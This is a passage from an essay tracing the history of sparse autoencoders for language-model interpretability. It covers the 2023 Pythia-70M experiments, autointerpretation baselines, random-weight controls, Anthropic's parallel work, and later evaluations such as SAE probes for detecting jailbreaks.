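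The comparison was not quite even, because an SAE feature has a bias as well as a direction. The bias is almost always negative, so the ReLU sets weak activations to zero and removes much of the noise. Cunningham tested whether the bias caused the learned features' advantage. Without their biases, the learned features still scored significantly higher than neurons and random directions. Adding similar biases to neurons and random directions raised their scores slightly at most, which suggests that the learned directions themselves were better. The bias did matter when scoring used only random fragments, because learned features without it were then almost useless for predicting activations.

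This was the only MLP dictionary that Cunningham had scored, and it had 2,048 entries for 2,048 neurons, so it was not overcomplete. The result is evidence that individual neurons are poor units for interpreting this layer, but it doesn't show that the layer has more features than neurons, which superposition predicts.

### Why combined scores misled in the residual stream

In the residual stream of layer 2, the learned features scored no higher on average than the individual coordinates. When Cunningham then scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, the learned features beat every baseline on both.

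This happened because many coordinates stay highly active throughout a fragment, for example in text that consists largely of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" is enough to tell these fragments from random ones, even if it doesn't predict which tokens within them have the highest activations.

Suppose a coordinate has activations of 8, 10, 8 and 10 in a top fragment and 0, 2, 0 and 2 in a random one. The simulator predicts 9, 9, 10 and 10 for the first and 0, 0, 1 and 1 for the second. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is zero within each fragment but 0.96 across all eight tokens, because the simulator correctly predicted which fragment was high.

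The learned features with the highest MCS scored better than the coordinates even on the combined test. Their explanations included "instances of the indefinite article 'a'". Cunningham suggested that the features on which dictionaries agree most may simply be common ones with simple meanings, so the higher scores do not show that recurring across dictionaries makes a feature more interpretable.

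### All six layers

Huben and colleagues extended the residual-stream comparison to all six layers in September, with 150 features per method and dictionaries twice as large as the residual stream. On the combined fragments, the learned features now had a large advantage in the early layers, but it shrank with depth. They matched ICA in layer 4 and barely beat the baselines in the last layer.

The paper suggests that the decline may occur because SAEs work less well in later layers, or because later features are harder to explain from the text that activates them. For instance, a feature that prepares the model to predict a closing bracket is easiest to recognise by its effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

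The scores were modest in absolute terms, even in the early layers. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.31. The two highest-scoring features were explained as "the number '5'", with a note about weaker activity on names, and as words beginning with "w". The lowest-scoring feature was explained as "actions performed by a subject or object".

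The coordinates had also lost their July advantage over random directions. This may be partly because the paper replaced negative activations with zeros for both baselines.

All scores were much lower on random fragments alone, but the learned features still beat the baselines, especially in early layers. This test probably understates their advantage, because sparse features are rarely active in 320 randomly chosen tokens. Another control limited PCA and ICA to the number of active directions per token that an SAE typically used. This removed only a small part of the difference between the SAE and baseline scores, so sparsity alone did not explain it.

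Dictionary size made little difference to the average score, even for dictionaries smaller than the residual stream. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, and their features were about as interpretable, which is a good reason to use them. But since small dictionaries scored about as well, the scores can't show how many features the model has.

In the MLPs, many learned features were still more interpretable than neurons, but dead features remained a serious problem outside the early layers. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score, leaving fewer live features than neurons.

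### Stronger baselines

ICA did best among the baselines, even though the 2023 implementation was probably weak. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *ICA Lens* that the September paper used a standard implementation that often fails to converge on language model activations. On GPT-2 small, with a million activation vectors, only 2 of 12 layers passed a strict convergence test. Liu and Han rescaled every vector to length 1 and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged, which raised the number of accepted layers to 10.

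The improved ICA was competitive with public SAEs at sparse probing, which tests whether a few components can identify a concept. It also beat them at targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether changing a few components affects one concept and leaves others alone. The second result is weaker evidence because Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the perturbation test fails several reliability checks at its standard settings, and recommended against using it for SAEs.

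Liu and Han did not repeat the autointerpretation scoring on Pythia-70M, so how much the SAE outscores a well-fitted ICA there is unknown. Since the two methods already scored equally in layer 4, a better fit could make ICA score higher in the later layers. But ICA can't find more components than there are dimensions, so it can't replace an overcomplete dictionary.

The advantage over neurons also appeared in a much larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared 100 random SAE features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random MLP neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write explanations and predict activations. The features scored significantly higher. Besides readability, features can be judged by how well they help researchers trace how a model produces an output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that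 researchers have rarely tried neurons as the units for this tracing, so the benefit of SAEs there is unknown.

### Transformers with random weights

Beating the baselines does not show that a well-explained feature reflects anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of three versions with random weights. One version was the model before training. The other two had new random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones. One of these two kept the trained model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and the other did not. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained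 model with fresh random noise, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

The SAEs were top-k, with 64 times as many features as dimensions and 32 active per token. Heap and colleagues scored 100 random features from each SAE using fuzzing, a test that takes less compute. In fuzzing, a language model sees examples with some tokens marked and judges from the explanation whether the marks are in the right places. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control was close to chance.

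This is probably because a random transformer still carries information about which token it has received. An SAE can then learn a feature for the word "trainers" or "papers", as it did in the untrained Pythia-6.9B, and a language model can easily explain it. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, so the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and were still easy to explain.

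This undermines the use of a high average score as proof that an SAE has found something the model learned. The high-scoring features from 2023 are open to this criticism because many of them were about single letters, digits or words. The score also doesn't measure how much of the model's activity an SAE captures. An SAE on Pythia-1B with only 4 active features per token differed clearly from the larger SAEs in how well it reconstructed activations, but its interpretability scores were similar.

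The comparison with neurons, PCA and ICA is less affected, because all the methods received the same activations from the same trained model, so the differences between them can't come from training. Random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M, which the 2023 work used, also scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as models grew. Heap and colleagues still describe the curves for Pythia-70M as similar. The version of their paper presented at ICLR 2026 limits the claim to "many settings".

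The scoring method was different too. According to EleutherAI, the average of fuzzing and a related test has a correlation of 0.61 with the 2023-style score, so they share only about 37% of their variance. The most direct check would be 2023-style scores for a random Pythia-70M, which nobody has published. Recurrence gives some evidence that the July features depend on training, because Riggs chose them for their high MCS and recurrence fell sharply in Gerasimov and colleagues' untrained GPT-2.

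Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model but randomized parts of the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Explanations of these features were 88% accurate at identifying text that activated them, compared with 90% for a normal SAE. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

The restriction still leaves room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, and the encoder was free to learn. The closest match to the random directions used in 2023 is their SAE with a frozen random encoder, which could learn only its thresholds and decoder. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Scores therefore fall when the directions that detect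 features are truly random, as they did in Cunningham's comparison.

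## The September 2023 paper and what followed

In September 2023, Cunningham, Riggs and Huben turned their posts into a paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, with Aidan Ewart and Sharkey. Ewart contributed equally with Cunningham and Riggs, and Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, supervised the project. They presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop that year and published it at ICLR 2024, whose record lists Huben first. The record also lists Riggs under the surname Smith, which confirms that Riggs was the "Logan Smith" whom Sharkey credited with noticing the mistake in the L1 term.

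In June, Cunningham and Riggs had asked for a few thousand dollars, and by September they had several backers. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied computing through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for the models that wrote and tested explanations. The Long Term Future Fund supported Riggs, and Open Philanthropy supported Huben. Cunningham had help from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Each SAE needed little computing power, training on 5 to 50 million activation vectors in under an hour on a single A40 graphics card.

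The main target was now the residual stream, in Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. The SAE was also simpler than Conjecture's, because one matrix M served as both encoder and decoder:

```
c    = ReLU(Mx + b)
x̂    = Mᵀc
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · (sum of the entries of c)
```

Each row of M is a dictionary feature of length 1, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The L1 term is no longer divided by the dictionary size. Huben and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder because they expected the directions that detect and represent a feature to be nearly the same. Tying also halved the memory and avoided having to choose which direction to interpret. Tying did not hurt results in the residual stream, but it made some MLP results worse.

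### Changing the model's answer

The paper's main new experiment tested whether the features affect what the model does. It used indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob". The aim was to make the model answer as if the sentence had named Vanessa instead of Bob, by changing as few features as possible in layer 11 of Pythia-410M.

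First, the model processes the Vanessa sentence, and the experimenter saves its output and the activation c̄ of every feature at every token. The model then processes the Bob sentence up to layer 11, where the experimenter replaces each activation vector x with

```
x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ     (sum over the chosen features j)
```

Here fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and cⱼ is its activation on the Bob sentence. The model finishes its computation from x′. The KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, measures how far the resulting predictions still are from those for the Vanessa sentence.

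Huben and colleagues chose the features with the ACDC algorithm, which ranks them so that each additional change usually brings the output closer to the target. They averaged the divergence over 50 examples and ranked the directions of each method separately. For the same change in output, the SAE needed fewer and smaller edits than PCA. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

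However, the SAE could not bring the divergence down to zero. PCA with all its components describes a vector exactly, so changing every component turns x into the Vanessa vector. Changing every SAE feature replaces only the part of x that the SAE reconstructed, and the rest still comes from the Bob sentence. Sparser dictionaries reconstructed less, so they left more divergence.

This is better evidence that the features matter to the model than a readable explanation would be, but it covers one task and omits ICA, the strongest baseline in the autointerpretation tests. Successful editing may also be weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues reported that, on a later set of causal editing tests, SAEs with partly randomised components scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

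Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, returned to the IOI task with a more demanding comparison, against features they built for GPT-2 small using knowledge of the task. For each name, they averaged the activations over prompts with that name in a given role and subtracted the overall average. Some newer SAEs could edit the names and their order about as well as these supervised features if they were trained on IOI prompts, whereas the 2023 SAEs had been trained on general text. The researchers also found that SAEs sometimes split what seemed to be one concept into many features.

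### Apostrophes and closing parentheses

Huben and colleagues also studied individual features. One was active mostly on apostrophes and sometimes, more weakly, on other punctuation. Removing this feature lowered the next-token score of "s" more than that of any other token, as one would expect if the model used the feature to complete words like "let's". The removal also lowered the scores of about 12,000 other tokens, and the published plot leaves out changes smaller than 0.1.

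The feature responded to only some apostrophes. Other features responded to the apostrophes in "I'll" or "don't", and one responded to the apostrophe in names like "O'Brien". The residual stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes was polysemantic. The team found the feature by searching for features that were active on an apostrophe after "Dave", so this example shows that clear features exist but not how common they are.

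A second case study traced the causes of a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that promoted various tokens containing a closing parenthesis. The team took 20 contexts in which the feature's activation was at least half its maximum, removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, and measured how far the parenthesis feature's activation fell. Repeating this for the most important features produced a tree of causes across earlier layers. Those earlier features responded to text that comes before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

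Removing one feature at a time can miss redundant causes, because if either of two features is enough to activate the target, removing only one has no effect. Building the tree also requires running the model on examples. When the team tried to find connections from the weights alone, by passing a layer 4 feature through the MLP and comparing the result with layer 5 features, it found nothing meaningful.

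### What the dictionaries missed

Replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction of it raised the model's perplexity on the Pile from 25 to 40. A dictionary could therefore have readable features and still omit much of the information the model used to predict text.

Later SAEs have done better. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed four layers of Pythia-1.4B, which raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398. Perplexity rose by 15%, compared with 60% in 2023. The SAEs had 65,536 features each, with 320 active per token, and were trained on 500 million tokens. Each SAE also received activations from the unmodified model, so errors in one layer did not distort the next SAE's input.

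Many MLP features died even without a sparsity penalty, whereas residual-stream dictionaries could be at least four times as wide as the activations before features began to die. Huben and colleagues suggested that the neurons' non-linearity leaves much of the MLP activation space unused, so features can easily get stuck where they hardly ever activate. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more MLP features alive.

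The team also looked for a natural setting of the L1 coefficient and found none. As it rose, fewer features were active and reconstruction got worse, with a smooth tradeoff between the two. Huben and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but said confirming it would take many more experiments.

The argument for the MMCS assumed a single correct dictionary, so it fails if several decompositions are equally good. Two SAEs could then disagree without either being wrong. A high MMCS would still show that training reliably finds the same features, but it could not identify the correct dictionary or its size.

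The smooth curve is weak evidence for this, though. An L1 penalty removes features that reduce reconstruction error by less than they add to the penalty. Even if a model had one true set of features, with strengths spread over a wide range, a rising penalty would remove them gradually and the curve would be smooth. SAEs trained with different random seeds don't learn the same features, which is more direct evidence.

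### Anthropic's parallel work

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported that SAEs had found interpretable features in a small transformer at Anthropic. Huben published *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* three days later. The main differences were these:

| | Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and co-authors | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
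| Language model | Pythia-70M and 410M, with 6 and 24 layers | Purpose-built, with 1 layer |
| Parameters outside the embeddings | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 |
| Main target | Residual stream, 512 and 1,024 wide | 512 MLP neurons |
| Activation vectors for training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied | Separate |
| Dead features | Left alone | Reset during training |

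Huben wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, but did not know how directly the 2022 report had influenced Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs, and said their own team had been exploring SAEs in parallel as one of several approaches. They also described Cunningham's project as a parallel investigation, and cited its September preprint and the posts that led to it: the June replication, Huben's post on the two clusters of features, Riggs's posts on the MLP and the residual stream, and Cunningham's on autointerpretation.

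Anthropic's separate encoder helps when features overlap. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). When only the first is present, with strength 1, a tied encoder gives the second an input of 0.6. A bias of −0.6 would bring this to zero, but would also reduce the second feature's activation from 1 to 0.4 when it is present. An untied encoder can use the weights (0, 1.25) for the second feature, which give exactly 0 for the first direction and 1 for the second. Bricken and colleagues found that their encoders had learned weights offset from the feature directions in this way. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights.

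At four points in training, Anthropic redirected dead features toward inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Other features activated on only about one token in ten million. Almost none of these were interpretable, whereas almost all the more active features were. Bricken and colleagues suspected that this split partly explained Huben's two clusters. Their explanation fits the many inactive features that Cunningham and Riggs had seen in June.

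The two teams' findings support each other. Anthropic found features for German text and capitalised titles like those Riggs had found in Pythia-70M. It also trained two one-layer transformers from different random seeds and compared when their features were active. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Cosine similarity could not have measured this similarity, since the two models' neurons have no reason to correspond.

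Anthropic also saw an early sign of the problem with automated scores that Heap and colleagues later studied. SAE features from a transformer with randomised weights had a higher median score than those from the trained one, although human raters preferred the trained model's features. Explanations of the trained model's features also predicted which next tokens a feature promoted with a median accuracy of 74%, compared with 50%, or chance, for the randomised model.

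### Sharkey's assessment

After both papers had appeared, Sharkey was "reasonably happy" with the 2022 report and estimated it had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. Even the upper figure is modest, which makes sense because Anthropic was already investigating SAEs. Sharkey also thought the two follow-up projects partly justified Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results.

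Sharkey expected SAEs to remain a central method but listed several unsolved problems besides the undershooting caused by the L1 penalty. SAEs find directions that can be separated in the activations, but these may not be the directions that matter most to the network's computation. The features are also probably too fine-grained. SAEs don't automatically summarize how features interact, and they did not deal well with attention heads that do several unrelated things.

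### Larger models and practical tests

Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in 2024. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Huben noted that the SAE design had hardly changed in eight months. Huben's main concern was that researchers could not count on an SAE to find a particular feature, or all the features in an area such as safety. Huben also warned that feature names could mislead, and estimated from a graph that less than 10% of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature's activations were strong enough for the name to fit.

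Researchers can test this concern directly with games, because they know what a good model should represent. In March 2024, Huben reported that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the whole activation vector, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed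 only about half the gap.

A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded useful information. The same weakness raised Pythia-70M's perplexity in 2023. The probe result does not prove that the SAE missed a feature the model uses, because the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, but the SAE was still less useful for this task. After this and similar results elsewhere, Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority while keeping them as a tool.

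In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAE probes where they expected readable features to help most: with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

SAEs seem more useful for exploring data when researchers do not yet know what to look for. Smith and colleagues used them to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited. They also thought SAEs were promising for investigating puzzling model behaviour. The advantage is uncertain, though, because Kantamneni and colleagues could find misleading patterns in datasets about as well with simpler methods.

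SAEs remain in wide use in 2026, and researchers can download ready-made collections for models such as Gemma and Llama. Some researchers no longer treat each feature as a basic unit. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in May 2026, describes concepts that lie along curves or surfaces in activation space. For temperature, one SAE feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and each covers only part of the curve. Goodfire groups features by how their activations depend on one another, then examines the space that each group spans. It found many curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B this way.

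Curved concepts could be one reason why, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, SAEs divide the same region of activation space along different directions.
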